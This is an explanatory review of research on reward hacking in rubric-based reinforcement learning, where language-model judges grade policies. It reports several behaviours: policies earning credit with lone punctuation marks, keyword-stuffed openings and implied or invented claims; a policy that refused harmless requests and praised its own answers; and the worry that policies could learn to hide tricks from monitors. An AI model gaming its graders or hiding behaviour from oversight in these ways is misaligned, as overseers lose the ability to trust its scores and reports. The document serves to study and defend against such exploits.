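The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, but the policies they trained turned out very differently. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while the 4-billion-parameter judge that trained the 89.6% policy had the lowest agreement. A fixed set contains responses that models normally write, so it doesn't test a judge on the odd text that a policy produces after a thousand steps of training to raise that judge's scores.

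A judge that agrees with humans on one ordinary set of examples may agree with them less often on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on a small subset of software repositories until its labels exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, they matched 51.9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning, since policies hacked the judges that learned to reason by GRPO alone. They also found that longer reasoning helped. Hacking was worse with judges that wrote about 43 tokens before grading than with those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote about 980 gave the best results.

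A less favorable explanation also fits these results. A judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool one fools both. In that case, the reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b more closely but were no better at recognizing good writing. The high reference scores can't show which explanation is right, because the reference judge gave high grades to responses that refused to do the task.

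### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

A single reference judge is easier to fool than several unrelated ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models from three different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

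The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the small model that Gunjal and colleagues had used to score answers against rubrics. In others it was a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which had been the reference judge in the Meta experiments. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%.

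Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy learned was real. Every 25 steps, they looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge now marked as met but had marked as not met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects, counted by weight:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

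Suppose a reply to the dizzy patient newly earns credit for telling her to contact the prescriber (weight 5), listing warning signs (3) and explaining the likely cause (2). If all three panel judges find no warning signs in the reply, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one judge finds some, the rate is zero, so disagreement on the panel lowers the measured rate.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
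|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent progress in each 25-step window came from credit that no panel member would have given. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points from the same starting level. As in the work on reward models, larger policies scored higher with the reference judges but exploited the training judge about as much as smaller ones did.

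GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time, yet the starting level was 39%, partly because most criteria are not met at first. The judge gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of all medical criteria and missed deserved credit on 6.8%. If an untrained policy met 25 of 100 criteria, a judge with those error rates would correctly credit about 18 of the 25 and wrongly credit about 10 of the others. More than a third of its credits would be undeserved before the policy had learned to exploit anything. A rubric judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of its positive marks, which GRPO reinforces.

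Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, showed the same difference between the judges. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450 while its reward kept rising. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316 at step 450.

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits and had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each one. The descriptions fell into three groups of roughly equal size:

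- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** A criterion requires the reply to list warning signs and say when to seek urgent care, and the judge accepts a reply that does only one of these.
- **Treating something implied as if it were stated (34.6%).** A reply tells the patient to call if she is worried, and the judge infers that she knows which symptoms to worry about.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** A criterion requires the reply to explain that the tablets can lower blood pressure when she stands up, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

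GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly identical for the two judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general. It also suggests that these policies made the same errors more frequent, whereas the Llama policy developed an elaborate deception. However, one language model described the errors and another sorted them, so those models may partly explain why the errors divide so neatly into types.

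A policy can exploit loose matching without any change to its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which developers used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions given to a model. A judge in the system gave a lot of credit for certain keywords, so the optimizer produced instructions that made the model begin every explanation with a fixed introduction full of them. This raised the score without adding any meaning.

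### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It relies on a policy writing much better responses when it can read the rubric. The panel graded the untrained medical policy as meeting about 25% of the rubric by weight without seeing it and 75% with the rubric in its instructions.

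The check has three steps:

1. The policy reads the prompt together with the rubric and writes ten responses.
2. A program calculates how probable the policy finds each token of those responses, once with the rubric in view and once without.
3. The program subtracts the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

self-internalization gap = average of [log P(token | prompt) − log P(token | prompt and rubric)]

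If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. Good training should bring the gap closer to zero, because the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. If the policy instead learns tricks that work only on the training judge, the gap stops shrinking.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then leveled off or reversed, at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. The training judge's scores did not show when this happened, because they were highest at or near the end. In three medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward peaked.

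The benefit is small because the panel's scores declined only slightly after their peak. The gap would be more useful in a run like those at Meta, where the reference scores collapsed, but nobody has reported testing it there. It is also reliable only if the rubric describes a good response. Under gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the responses were getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

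### When the rubric is the flaw

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong responses. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking a panel of three models to compare the final medical policy, trained with gpt-oss-120b, with the original Qwen model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

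The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged longer responses because 90.2% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. In the earlier rubric for the dizzy patient, not telling the patient to stop the tablets was worth 4 points out of 14. If such criteria carried only 8.6% of the weight, avoiding that dangerous advice would be worth 1.2 points, less than explaining the likely cause.

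Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained policy met 42.5% of the criteria for what to mention, by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria for avoiding misleading content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Longer answers also gave the model more chances to be wrong. As responses to the same prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims didn't rise. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the cause by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

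How bad the trained responses were depends partly on the panel's instructions. For grading without rubrics, these listed conciseness among five qualities to rate and favored a short, accurate response over a long one with several errors. Some patients might want the longer reply, but the drop in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste, and it appeared in all three models' ratings.

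The effect was weaker with HealthBench's prompts and rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and on things to avoid. The panel's average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Among prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the panel favored the trained policy when judging with the rubric but the original when judging without it on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% of the main set. This complicates the good HealthBench result for gpt-oss-120b, because a benchmark that also rewards answers for what they include will miss some of the same faults.

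A stronger judge still helped. In both medicine and science, the overall rating fell less than half as much under gpt-oss-120b as under GPT-4o-mini. However, each setting had only one training run, and no people rated the trained policy's responses.

### Which flaw will a policy find first?

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but most never matter because the policy doesn't come across them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to math problems with a known answer, so the researchers could use a hidden rule-based checker as a reference with few or no errors.

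One study tested 14 types of worthless response, including lone punctuation marks, bare claims to be correct and opening phrases with no solution after them, and measured how often judges accepted each type (the false-positive rate). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded a policy's ordinary answers with 98.7% accuracy but accepted a single punctuation mark on 69% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model from 2026, accepted it on 84.7%, though it rejected nearly all the other worthless responses. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 types on at most 1.5% of problems.

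A flaw can affect training only if the policy writes the pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get exposure, the expected number of rewarded bad responses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them consist only of a punctuation mark, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure, or expected number of these responses rewarded per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1. If another 0.3% only claim to be correct and the judge accepts 90% of them, their exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.9 = 0.7. The punctuation marks earn more than four times as many rewards, though a developer who looked only at the judge's acceptance rates would worry about the bare claims.

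The researchers tested the idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and seven judges. The policy almost never wrote the patterns by itself, so before GRPO they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless answers that used the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated the shares so that every pattern appeared at each level.

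The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6, and the one the policy initially wrote most often came first in only 2.

For 24 of the runs, Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each quantity separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

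| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 0.937 |
| Share of responses with the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The last figure is below 0.5, meaning that policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. With only four judges in this comparison, the reversal could be a coincidence. A judge's accuracy is also the same for every pattern, so it can't be used to predict which pattern would come first. However, one judge with 97.9% accuracy was hacked on hard problems in all three runs, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was hacked in one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but also much more likely to accept a punctuation mark.

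False-positive rates alone did fairly well in this test. Exposure did better in six further runs, for which the researchers seeded just two patterns, chosen so that ranking them by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by one of the factors multiplied to get it. Each time, the model exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The start of exploitation was also roughly predictable. A formula fitted to the main runs puts it at about step 89 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 410 for 0.7, well past the end of these 300-step runs. In the six further runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula predicted.

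Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern takes over. In some runs, a second pattern later displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once most responses in a group contain the first pattern, the policy gains only from responses the judge is more likely to accept.

### Why hard problems make it worse

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO compares responses within each group, which helps explain this. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem. Seven are honest attempts that fail, and the eighth is a punctuation mark that the judge accepts. The punctuation mark gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125.

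The standard deviation is 0.354, using a divisor of seven as Lyu and colleagues do. The accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.47, and each honest failure has −0.35. In general, if the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has this advantage:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight responses, the advantage is only 0.54. The punctuation mark is then compared with correct answers that the judge accepts nearly every time. A pattern that the judge accepts less often than the group's average will become less likely over many groups, even though it sometimes earns a reward.

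This result is awkward for developers because a policy has the most to learn from hard problems. Switching to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would shrink the difference in these runs, but an accepted response would still count about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

### How far the prediction reaches

The evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 14 known patterns and math problems with whole-number answers. Without seeding, the policy exploited none of the patterns. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses contained any of them, so its exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Among the patterns that policies exploited first, the lowest exposure was about 70 times higher. In the main runs, worthless responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a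 developer would include by accident. The six further runs used a more plausible 3% to 3.8%.

The Llama policies at Meta learned to deceive their judges without seeding, and at least one took around a thousand steps to develop its strategy. An audit of the starting policy would probably have missed this, because it can measure exposure only for patterns that the auditors know to look for and that the policy already writes. Those policies also received graded scores instead of a pass or fail. A slightly more flattering self-assessment could have earned a slightly higher score, so the policy could have built up its deception in small steps. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Lyu and colleagues could not have observed the effect because their judges gave only a pass or fail.

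## Which repairs work, and who has reason to pay for them?

A stronger judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and KL penalties did little in the experiments that tested them. Other repairs retrain the judge, change which criteria count, or add an outside check. A developer who cares only about product quality will pay for a repair if the improvement in the responses customers see is worth more than the repair costs.

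### Teaching the judge about known tricks

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges often accept strings that contain no answer, such as a lone colon or a promise to solve the problem step by step. To fix this, the researchers cut off model-written solutions after the opening, labeled the fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training examples. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the strings that had fooled other judges and still graded ordinary answers well.

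The repair is cheap because a program can make the training examples by truncating text, and the retrained judge costs no more to run. Any developer who trains with this kind of judge has a reason to pay for the repair, since a policy that answers every question with only a colon is useless as a product.

However, resistance to one trick doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge may reject nearly every other worthless response but still accept a lone punctuation mark, and that fine-tuning can make this weakness worse. A developer therefore has to repeat the test after every change to the judge. A list of tricks written in advance probably wouldn't have included the invented requirements that fooled GPT-4.1 in the Meta experiments.

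*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates the search for flaws in a reward model. A second policy learns, through reinforcement learning, to write poor responses that the reward model scores highly. These responses are then added to the reward model's training data as examples to reject. The method can find flaws that nobody has listed, and the paper reports less reward hacking afterwards. But it requires an extra reinforcement-learning run, so a developer who will use the reward model many times has the most reason to pay for it. The method also needs a separate check that the responses are poor, and it will miss any flaw that this check shares with the reward model.

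### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics and the judge accepts any reply that opens with a tidy bulleted summary, that summary earns credit on all those prompts at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the target less predictable in *Rubric Dropout* by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward.

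The judge grades the whole rubric in one call, as usual. A program then drops, say, half the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It drops the same criteria for all responses to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable in GRPO. The program draws a new selection at every training step.

Suppose a reply beats its group's average on some criteria, and f is the share of criteria that the program drops. If it drops each criterion independently, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

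average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (weighted lead on each criterion)²

Two replies to the dizzy patient might each lead by 4 points, the first by gaining all 4 on one criterion and the second by gaining 1 on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average. The first reply's lead is equally likely to be 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. A trick that works on a single criterion therefore gives a noisier training signal than a reply that is better all round. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

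They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge and scored the policies every 20 steps on two other sets of prompts, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. HealthBench-Hard contains 1,000 of the most difficult HealthBench conversations, and ResearchQA contains questions about research topics. The table gives the average reference score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

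| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the second run averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The two identical runs differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this difference, but they ran that setting only once.

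Dropout slowed the hacking but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. At that step, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit that Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied on 34.7% of science criteria, down from 43.4%.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the same science policy peaked at 67.5 near step 200, while the dropout runs ended at about 53. A developer who pays for occasional checks by a reference judge and stops at the peak gets a much better policy than one who uses dropout and trains to the end. Dropout raised the peak by only 2.3 points, so its main benefit is limiting the damage from stopping too late. It is still worth using because it takes one line of code and no extra judge calls.

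A developer could also pay for a better training judge. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, a call with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0006 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0135 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading the 76,800 responses in a modest training run would cost $46 with the first and $1,037 with the second. The better judge is affordable at that scale, but the price difference matters more in a run with hundreds of millions of responses.

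Dropping a criterion has little effect if another covers nearly the same thing. For example, "lists warning signs" may appear with "names symptoms that need urgent care" and "says when to call an ambulance". If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair.

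### Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout never adds a criterion, so it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Two methods from 2025 change the rubric's content as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* has a model compare pairs of responses during training and turn the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu*, a project that trained a model to write long research reports, includes criteria against unwanted behavior in its evolving rubrics.

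For example, replies to the dizzy patient might start listing many unrelated side effects. A model that compares one of these replies with a shorter one could add the criterion "leaves out side effects unrelated to dizziness". The new criterion can catch a flaw that nobody predicted, as long as the model writing the criteria detects it. The developer pays for the additional comparisons and for grading replies on the new criteria.

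Product quality is a reason to pay for this even without any hacking. *RuACT* (2026) examined medical training with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It found that when the judge checked a group of responses against a criterion, every response got the same mark 60.88% of the time, which provided no training signal. All the responses failed in 25.19% of checks and all passed in 35.69%.

When every response passes a criterion, the method uses a model to split it into finer criteria that some responses fail. When every response fails, the method adds the criterion to the prompt as a hint, then trains the policy to give the hinted response without the hint. Hints work because the policy can often meet the criterion already. In one test, adding the missing criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%. The full method scored 40.12 on HealthBench, compared with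 37.62 for GRPO, and 69.44 on ResearchQA, compared with 64.82.

Splitting criteria into finer ones might also expose some tricks. Once every response in a group earns undeserved credit for the same criterion, the credit cancels out, and GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the trick. Finer criteria could give the responses different scores again, but only if the judge applies them properly. In *RuACT*, finer criteria modestly raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge, from 57.74% to 60.77%.

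### Requiring evidence for each criterion

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. In one example, a patient asks how often he needs checkups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on where he lives. The rubric requires the policy to ask for his location, but the response only notes that guidelines differ between regions. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

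They had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. One version kept the generic statements but removed everything needed to meet the criterion, and the other kept the required content but removed the generic statements. Two training judges then graded the edited responses.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
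|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A sound judge would withdraw nearly all the credit in the first column. GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 18%, and GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, withdrew 30.2%. Some of the remaining credit may be deserved, because GPT-5.5 may not have removed all the content. But even one undeserved credit can make GRPO reinforce a response it should have discouraged.

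MetaRubric changes the reward in several ways:

1. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. They measure whether the response fulfills the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts.
2. A small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts that the response should contain. Its correct answers add to the reward.
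3. After each stage of training, a program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often.
4. A model may also propose a clearer wording for one criterion. The new wording must bring the judge closer to a set of reference judgments without changing the requirement.

A reply that tells the dizzy patient to "watch for warning signs" without naming any might get 0.9 for fulfillment, 0.8 for support and 0 for content, so it would earn nothing for that criterion. The small model also couldn't use the reply to answer a question about which symptom needs urgent care.

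The next table compares the trained policies on two tests. PubMedQA consists of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, so a program can mark it. The HealthBench-Hard figures are scores for accuracy given by GPT-5.5. Dr. GRPO is the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Policy and test | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
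| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beats GRPO in every row, but Dr. GRPO achieves at least 70% of that gain without repairing the judge. On PubMedQA, the two Qwen3-8B policies differ by two questions out of 500. Each result comes from a single training run.

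MetaRubric's evidence checks, which target undeserved credit, contributed less than its changes to the rubric. Removing the checks lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points, while freezing the wording and weights of the criteria lowered it by 3.17. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final version of the rubrics, it scored 9.04, below the 10.56 that ordinary GRPO reached. They take this as a sign that the rubric has to change along with the policy's errors.

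The results don't include a repeat of the deletion test with the new scoring, so it is unknown how much undeserved credit still gets through. The check on new wordings also has a weakness. In the HealthBench configuration, GPT-5.4-mini grades the training responses, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference judgments, so a revision could pass because it suits that model's tendencies. The same model still gave 69.8% of its credits after the required content was deleted.

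The method needs a second version of every prompt with one fact changed, a bank of questions, a reader model and longer judge outputs. A developer who wants better scores would try Dr. GRPO first, since it costs nothing extra, and might then pay for the evidence checks in a medical product, where a missing warning can do harm. The deletion test is easier to justify because it takes 2,000 edits and 3,000 judge calls and can show before training starts that a judge rewards empty statements.

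### A critic with an outside validator

Some claims can be settled without relying on a judge's opinion. In *RLAC* (2026), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a second model acts as a critic that looks for the weakest point in a response, and an outside validator decides whether the critic is right:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, for example biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each response and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date of birth.
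3. The validator checks it. For biographies, it compares the claim with Wikipedia, and for code, it runs a test that the critic proposed.
4. If the critic has found a real error, the response counts as bad and the criticism as good. If not, the response counts as good and the criticism as bad.
5. DPO trains both the policy and the critic on these results.

The method tries to check only the requirement a response is most likely to fail, because a response that fails it cannot meet them all. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims and one is false. Checking every claim and averaging the results gives it 29/30, or 0.97. The critic's approach needs one check instead of 30, and gives the biography 0 if the critic picks the false claim.

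The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. The critic started from the same model.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every claim | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic picks the claims to check | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

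The critic's approach gave slightly better accuracy with less than a fifth of the checks, but the policy still made about three false claims per biography. The fact-checking system FactScore was both the validator and the measure of the final results, so any errors it misses would not appear in the table.

Training the critic matters because a policy learns to evade a frozen one. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic picked were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. The share of true claims in the policy's output was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the trained one (0.817), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the worse policy. The policy trained with the frozen critic reached that share partly by writing less, and its biographies contained 17.77 true claims instead of 21.58.

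The method also depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

The critic's approach raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with the dataset's own tests reached 55.9, although it used about 22,000 problems instead of 2,000 and ran 7.86 million tests instead of 192,000.

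The developer has to train a second model about as large as the policy, so the savings depend on the price of each check. At ten cents per check, the critic would save about $36,000 in the biography run. Unit tests cost almost nothing, so in programming the developer would be paying for the small gain in quality. In both cases the developer has a commercial reason to pay for this repair, because customers notice false facts and broken code.

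A validator is harder to use for advice. It could check whether dizziness is a known side effect of the patient's tablets, but not whether the reply alarms her more than it should. If the developer uses a language-model judge for that, the policy can again earn rewards by exploiting the judge.

### Detecting hacking in the training log

A developer who detects a trick early can stop the run and fix the rubric before the policy gets much worse. Detectors are difficult to test, though, because in an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting known flaws in a judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

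reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature

The policy is trained on the sum of two scores, which the researchers can track separately. Qwen3.5-27B gave both scores, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The four planted features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tested each one on health conversations and on general instructions, and the policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs.

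Policies began hacking as early as step 68, for friendly closings in health conversations, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in general instructions. They tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. This suggests that the timing depends on something exposure doesn't measure, since a harmless-looking habit can spread along with good answers before the policy exploits it. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs.

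The hacking sometimes lowered a policy's score on one benchmark but not on another. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and the policy trained without a planted feature scored 47.4. The policy that learned to add friendly closings scored 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training. On Arena-Hard, it scored 10.7, slightly above the 10.6 of the policy trained without the feature. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would see no reason to pay for a detector.

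The detector is an agent that runs on Qwen3.5-plus. It reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards from the log, but not the ordinary rubric scores. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the trick, counts how often the trick occurs at different steps and narrows down when it began. The table compares its estimates with those of a simpler monitor, which looks at 16 steps separately.

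| Planted feature | Actual start (step) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Friendly closings, health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The "actual" start is also an estimate, based on when the two parts of the reward separate and the trick becomes common among high-scoring responses. For the format run, it could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so the agent's estimate of step 383 is reasonable.

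The agent costs about five cents per run, which almost any developer could afford. But all six logs in the test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Stopping a healthy run could cost far more than running the agent. The agent also read complete logs after training had finished, when late responses made the tricks obvious. It might be less reliable at detecting hacking during a run.

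The planted features are also easy to count once the agent looks for them. A policy that invents plausible requirements and then claims to meet them, as in the Meta experiments, would leave fewer repeated words to find. The agent doesn't repair anything either. A developer could penalize the policy whenever a monitor reports a trick, but the policy might then learn to hide the trick from it.

### Unlisted flaws and stronger policies

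Retraining a judge on meaningless strings helps only with flaws that somebody has already found. Dropout, which removes some of the rubric's criteria, doesn't require anyone to know the trick, but it works best against tricks that depend on a few criteria. A response that fools the judge on every criterion earns an undeserved reward whichever criteria remain.

Adversarial search, changing rubrics, a trained critic and a detector that generates its own hypotheses can all find flaws that nobody has listed, but they still need a way to confirm that a flaw is real. In most of them, another language model does this, so a flaw that both models share can survive. A unit test or a reliable database can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, but only for claims that it can check.

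Yang and colleagues, like Fan and Yoon, trained policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used a judge nearly seven times the size of their policy. None of them set out to test a policy stronger than its judge. Qwen3-8B is newer than GPT-4o-mini and may be better at some of the tasks in the dropout experiments, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare the two models' abilities. The policy and critic were most evenly matched in the biography experiment, where both started as the same model. But the policy could not look up the validator's sources, so the graders had an advantage that they would lose on tasks without an outside check.

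## Is robustness that suffices for a product enough for alignment?

A developer has a commercial reason to fix a judge's flaws even if it never thinks about misaligned policies, and it can later use the same judge to supervise more capable models. If judges fixed for commercial reasons are robust enough for this, the commercial benefits will cover the cost of much alignment work.

### The case for relying on commercial incentives

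The argument has four steps:

1. A policy that fools its judge gives customers worse responses. Few people would pay for the Llama policy at Meta that refused harmless requests and praised its own answers.
2. Customers can move to a competitor, so a developer has to find and repair the flaws in its judges.
3. The pressure grows as models improve. A mistake by a model that works alone for days on a legal case costs more than a mistake in a short reply, so a reliable judge becomes more valuable.
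4. A judge grades the text, whatever caused it. A false claim about blood-pressure tablets is just as false if the policy is ignorant, has learned a trick or means to deceive, so a judge that reliably catches the claim will catch it in all three cases.

Alignment inherits the repairs only if the fourth step holds, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

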